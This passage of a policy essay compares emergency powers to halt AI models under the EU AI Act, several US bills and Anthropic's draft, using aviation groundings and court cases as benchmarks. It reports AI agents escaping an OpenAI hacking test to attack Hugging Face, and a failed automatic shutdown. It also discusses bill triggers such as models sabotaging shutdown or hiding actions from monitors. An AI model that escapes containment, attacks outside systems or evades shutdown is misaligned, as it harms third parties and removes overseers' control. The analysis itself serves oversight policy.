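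Barnett's immediate proposals are milder than a halt. He wants governments to track advanced chips, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and start sharing information with rival states. These measures should be easier to defend than an early halt, which would push regulators towards the kind of thin record that Lin rejected. They would also give officials better evidence if they later had to order a halt.

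### Measures that lasted

Aircraft groundings have a much better record. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. It later approved a detailed inspection that each plane had to pass, and the first planes returned to service three weeks after the accident. In 2013, the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 because of battery fires and let it fly again about three months later with a redesigned battery system.

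| Measure | Did the power fit the use? | Whom it affected | What would end it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction ban | No | Landlords in most of the country | A date, which the CDC kept moving | Struck down after almost a year |
| Workplace vaccination rule | No | 84 million workers | A six-month limit | Blocked within about ten weeks |
| Emergency tariffs | No | Importers of goods from nearly every country | No fixed date | Struck down after about a year |
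| Pentagon designation, California case | No | One company | Nothing, because it was permanent | Blocked within four weeks |
| Pentagon designation, Washington case | Yes, by two votes to one | The same company | No fixed date | Upheld, with a rehearing request pending |
| Health-worker vaccination rule | Yes, by five votes to four | Staff at federally funded facilities | No fixed date | Allowed, then withdrawn in 2023 |
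| 737 MAX 9 grounding | Yes | 171 aircraft | An inspection of each aircraft | Ended as planned |
| 787 grounding | Yes | One type of aircraft | An approved battery repair | Ended as planned |

The clearest difference is whether Congress wrote the power for that kind of use. The FAA's main job is to keep unsafe aircraft on the ground, so the groundings didn't depend on a new reading of an old law. Both groundings were also narrow, and each owner could end the restriction by making a repair or passing an inspection. But a narrow target isn't enough on its own. The Pentagon lost in court in California over a designation that named only one company.

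The 737 MAX grounding of 2019 also survived competitive pressure, lasting 20 months while Boeing's main rival, Airbus, went on selling aircraft. Regulators around the world had grounded the MAX too, so lifting the American ban early would not have let Boeing's customers fly it everywhere. Airlines also needed passengers to trust the aircraft again. An AI developer has less to gain from waiting if its users cannot see the danger and can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon.

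The eight cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often any design works. The column on whether the power fitted the use is partly circular, because for most measures it records what a court decided. Aviation also differs from AI in many ways. For example, an accident or a fire had already shown the danger before each grounding, and the FAA had decades of experience with aircraft.

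A fairer test would start with a random sample of emergency orders, including obscure ones that nobody challenged. Researchers could grade each order's legal basis, breadth and ending condition without knowing whether it was struck down or repealed, then compare the grades with what happened. The FAA publishes its emergency airworthiness directives, so aviation would be an easy place to start.

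## Testing the current AI proposals

The FAA's aircraft groundings lasted partly because Congress had written the agency's powers for that purpose. By early December 2026, European Union legislators had written a power to restrict AI models into law, while the United States had only proposals for one.

| Power | Status | Trigger | Who decides | What they may order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Action is "necessary and appropriate", sometimes after an expert panel's alert | European Commission | Repairs, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
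| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Secretary of homeland security | Proportionate action, up to a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July, since revised | An imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | Secretary of commerce | Suspension or restriction |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of December 2 | A serious and immediate danger | Secretary of commerce | An emergency halt, or a block on release |
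| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate on December 3 | A developer wants to release an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Refusal of approval |
| California's recommendations | Published on November 18 | An imminent catastrophe, not further defined | State officials | An emergency shutdown |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Pitched privately to lawmakers | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department, once a judge agrees | A block on release or use |

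None of the American proposals is close to becoming law. By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still with its committees that month (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). In the Senate, John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills. Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and could correct the drafting when they do.

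In the EU, intervention can start with an independent scientific panel, which may send the Commission a reasoned alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete EU-wide risk. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model, tell the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. This separates the people who raise the alarm from those who act on it. But it is not quite a tripwire, because the Commission need not respond to an alert and decides for itself when intervention is "necessary and appropriate".

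### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain a working way to stop their models. It would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants to keep AI from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

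The secretary could act once any of these had happened outside testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down
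- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires deaths or damage, so the secretary would not always have to wait for a disaster, but something must already have gone wrong. A convincing test showing that a model could design a pathogen would not be enough. The bill asks the agency to consider ensuring that companies can slow or restrict a model when there is a "credible risk" of an incident, but the secretary could not order them to do so until the incident occurred.

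An advantage of waiting for an incident is that the secretary must prove a past event instead of a forecast. But some of the events are very minor. A programming agent could meet the definition by hiding one action from a monitor, or by pursuing a goal of its own for a few minutes, while millions of people use the same model safely. The main limit on the secretary would then be the requirement that the response be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

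The Friday-night case exposes another gap, because nobody knows that night whether the model obtained its own weights and copied itself or a thief copied them. The first would be a loss of control, but the second probably would not, because the definition concerns what the model does. Also, the order would go to the "covered entity at issue", most naturally the developer, which cannot reach the cloud company's machines. A cloud company that only rents out computers might not count as a covered entity.

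### Forty-eight hours to object

A company would have 48 hours after an order to ask the secretary to reconsider, and it would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, after which the law would treat silence as a refusal. If an order were signed at 11:45 p.m. on Friday, the company would have to file by 11:45 p.m. on Sunday and might wait until the following Friday, when its request would be refused by default.

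Treating silence as refusal at least stops the secretary from delaying a lawsuit by never replying. But the official who signed the order would also decide whether it was a mistake, and could uphold it without reading the petition. The model timetable in the earlier discussion of review sends an unanswered request straight to a judge, which gives the secretary a reason to reply.

The bill lets the company go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order and doesn't require it to wait for the secretary first. But the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. An appeals court normally works from the agency's file and does not hear witnesses, so a file with almost no reasons in it would be hard to review.

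| Safeguard | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given to the developer | The exact grounds for the measure | No express requirement |
| Chance to respond | At least 10 working days beforehand, or promptly afterwards if the case is urgent | A petition within 48 hours afterwards |
| Outside review | EU courts, if the developer sues within about two months | A federal appeals court, if the developer sues within 60 days |
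| Fixed expiry date | None | None |

The secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident, the decision and each action ordered. The bill sets no deadline for this report and gives Congress nothing to vote on. An order would therefore last until the secretary lifted it or a court set it aside, though one more sentence in the bill could add an expiry date.

Companies would face civil penalties of up to $20 million a day for breaking the bill's emergency rules. But a violation caused by a "technical defect" would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed during the escape in September, and a similar failure during an emergency order might bring no penalty if the company repaired it in time. Excusing honest faults is reasonable, but the bill should then require companies to test their shutdown switches regularly.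 It requires an audit only after a company reports that it has carried out an order.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

The sponsors unveiled the bill on July 23, after the hack (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* notes that they cited the hack, which it describes as inadvertent and autonomous. But the published text has a drafting date of July 13, so its drafters may not have known about the hack when they chose the wording.

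The July agents had escaped from an internal OpenAI test of their hacking skills. Nobody is reported to have died in the attack, and investigators could hardly have proved $100 million in damage within days. OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to the agents, so nobody had told them to shut down. Unless the agents had hidden their actions from a monitor, the secretary would have had to cite a loss of control as grounds for intervening.

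OpenAI could reply that it had intended the agents to hack and that they had merely chosen the wrong target. That argument is weak if "goal" includes the target, but stronger if "goal" means completing the test. The government could point to one of the bill's examples of lost control, a model that alters safety restrictions without authorisation. Whether that example applied would depend on how the agents got out.

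A bigger obstacle is that the Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as structured testing in a controlled environment, among other conditions.

That definition helps OpenAI. If all structured testing had to be controlled, the drafters would not have needed to require control separately for red-teaming. "Other structured testing" therefore seems to include tests in less controlled settings, and the bill does not define it further. The agents were still working on OpenAI's test when they attacked. A broad exclusion also makes sense as policy, because developers might stop running their hardest tests if a bad result could shut down their products.

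The government could answer that the test ended where OpenAI's authority over the computers ended. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and its staff had to deal with a real intrusion. On OpenAI's reading, the secretary would have no power to respond if a model caused a blackout during a test, even though the bill is meant to prevent catastrophic harm. "Outside of" testing can naturally refer to where something happened as well as to the project it belonged to.

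The government's reading makes more sense of the bill, but a court could accept OpenAI's. Since 2024, American courts have had to interpret ambiguous laws themselves rather than defer to the agencies that enforce them. The Supreme Court's recent rulings on emergency powers also give officials little reason to expect a generous interpretation. An official might wait for legal advice while the agents were still breaking into computers.

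Adding one sentence would settle the matter: "Testing does not include conduct that affects a computer system whose owner has not agreed to take part." Developers could still provoke dangerous behaviour in a sealed test without fearing an order.

### Models that never leave the company

One of the models in the July attack had not been released, which raises a second problem. To be a covered entity, a company must operate an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It must also make "such technology" available to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

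If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill excludes unreleased models, but also most new products. A model launched in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so the secretary could not act against it in 2026, however many people used it. Congress is unlikely to have wanted to exempt widely used models just because they were new.

The test is better read as applying to the company's covered technology as a whole. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it would qualify, and the secretary could then give orders about any sufficiently expensive model it had, released or not. The phrase "a covered technology of such covered entity" elsewhere in the bill supports this reading because it implies that one company may have several covered technologies.

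Neither reading covers a laboratory that sells nothing and uses its models only for its own research. Such a laboratory could have a more dangerous model than any competitor. The agency could try to close this gap in its required annual revision of the definitions, but the revenue and access conditions are in the statute, and a court might decide that an agency cannot delete them by rule. Congress could avoid the dispute by covering any company that trains a model above the cost threshold.

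Even a clear power to intervene would probably not have stopped the July attack. Hugging Face ended the intrusion before anyone knew its source, and the bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The secretary could still have ordered OpenAI to stop running the models until it had repaired the test environment. To intervene during an attack, the government would need much faster reports, from victims as well as developers.

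EU law has a similar weakness. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could invoke that exemption for its unreleased model, while the Commission could argue that an attack on another company is no longer research.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary act before an incident. Its July version defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk may come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so the definition includes models used only inside the company.

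The July agents closely fit part of this definition, because one of the listed dangers is a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. The secretary would still have had to show that the loose agents might cause harm on that scale. A group of agents able to break into other companies could plausibly cause that much harm, but the harm at Hugging Face is not enough to prove it.

The power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model that could help someone release a pathogen poses a present risk for as long as it exists, even if no attack is coming. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but the drafters should decide whether the danger must be close in time or only has to exist.

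Another clause affects the common defence that rival models are just as capable. The definition excludes information that people can get elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model, so a developer could not use that exclusion by pointing to a competitor's chatbot. But the same definition covers help with a cyber weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", and a public chatbot arguably makes it available. Anthropic would have made this argument in June, and the definition has wording that supports each side.

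Outside testers, called independent verification organisations, would supply much of the evidence. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says that a tester who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, which may be too slow if an AI system escapes. Only the largest developers would have to hire such a tester, namely those that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. A laboratory with no revenue would therefore be exempt even if it had spent $20 billion on AI.

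Company employees may notice a danger earlier. The July version would let them report incidents confidentially, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this version has no whistleblower protection, although an earlier bill did. Employees could therefore lose their jobs for warning the government.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that officials could raise the computing threshold, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not lower it. Even at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, a developer two years from now could build an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing power and fall well below the threshold. Officials should be able to move the threshold in either direction.

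The penalties are tougher than those in the Kill Switch Act because they can apply to individuals. PolicyRisk lists up to ten years in prison and a $1 million criminal fine for wilfully violating an emergency order, as well as civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The threat of prison might deter an executive who would treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Such severe penalties make it more important for the order to state exactly what the company must do.

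The July bill also aimed to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations", according to Capitol Releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and has no binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill, has not formally joined the revised one.

### SAFE and MONITOR

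The SAFE AI Act has support from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs calls the halt power "targeted emergency authority" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three newest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Hugging Face might have been able to sue OpenAI under such a rule, whether or not the government issued an order.

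CAISI, the testing centre at the Commerce Department, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. This power belongs in ordinary regulation rather than a sudden order, because regulation lets developers argue over the limits beforehand.

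Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues object that this is a long wait given the pace of AI. The secretary could also halt a model before most of the system meant to produce evidence for such a decision is in place. An order in the first year could therefore rest on the same kind of hurried, disputed evidence as the June directive. Congress could reduce that danger by having two independent testers confirm the trigger until the permanent evaluators are in place.

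Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would check the models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare this to the Trump administration's current approach, but with authorisation from Congress. Approval at release would come too late to prevent an attack like the one in July, which involved a model that was still being tested. It would work much better for open-weight models, because any check on them has to come before publication.

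### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic wants Congress to give the government a narrow power to block AI models. Politico obtained the company's confidential draft bill in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A judge would have to find that the risk existed before the government could act.

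A spokesperson for Anthropic called these "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said the company had been advocating them since June. They have clear appeal for a company that had just lost two products to an unexplained letter, because involving a judge would make it much harder for officials to punish a developer they disliked. The figures also resemble those in California's law, so developers would not have to plan around an entirely new definition of catastrophe.

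Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) call the draft autocratic and accuse technology companies of dictating acceptable body counts. The complaint about body counts would apply to almost any numerical threshold, including the 10 deaths in Lieu's bill. Lieu's threshold is met only after those people have died, whereas Anthropic's draft requires only that the harm be imminent, so the government could sometimes act earlier under Anthropic's draft.

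The critics have a better argument about the word "only". A model about to help criminals steal $900 million or injure 40 people would stay on the market. If "only" also rules out export controls, Congress would remove the government's existing tool while adding a new one. The draft would also override some state laws, so a state might be unable to cover the smaller harms.

The procedure could delay intervention more than the threshold would. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine a developer and its models periodically, and would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. If they finished on Saturday night and took the full 72 hours, the department would hear on Tuesday night and only then go to the judge. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on their results. Evaluators might still worry that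 the developer would not hire them again, so the department should choose which evaluators examine each developer.

The bill also leaves unclear how likely the harm must be. Suppose an escaped model has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $2 billion, so a halt would easily be worthwhile, and in ordinary speech this is a risk of more than $1 billion in damage. But a judge might read "imminent" as "more likely than not" and refuse the halt. The bill should state a probability, or tie the trigger to a test result as the model timetable does.

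Anthropic has promised to revise the draft. The most useful change would let the department impose a 72-hour hold immediately but require a judge's approval to extend it. Anthropic would keep most of its protection against a political vendetta, and the government could stop a model that was copying itself without waiting for a judge.

### What the proposals usually include and leave out

All the federal proposals would give officials a power that Congress wrote for AI, and most name who would use it. That alone would give an order a stronger legal basis than the June directive had. The newer proposals are also meant to bring in evidence from outside the developer, either from independent organisations or from government evaluators. The Kill Switch Act lacks that check, but it has the clearest range of measures and requires companies to preserve the model's weights and tell users what will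 happen to their service.

Triggers are less well developed. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that three recent proposals, including California's, all assume that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it. The Kill Switch Act does name specific events, but the Hugging Face case shows that two lawyers with the same facts could still disagree about whether one had occurred.

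How an order would end gets the least attention. Hashim and colleagues compare the three newest bills by who tests the models, who can block them and when the powers begin, but not by how an order would expire. In their announcement, the SAFE sponsors promise "due process" but give no timetable. The Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, no requirement to explain an order to the company and no compensation for a mistaken halt. It would have officials consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure, but would not require a register of the hospitals and power companies that depend on each model.

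Disagreements between governments also need a rule. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American states have kept passing AI laws despite the Trump administration's opposition to regulation it considers burdensome. If Congress leaves stronger state laws in place and California adopts a shutdown power, a developer could satisfy federal testers and still be under a state shutdown order. A sensible rule would keep the stricter order in force for a few days while the two governments shared their evidence, then send any remaining disagreement to a single court.
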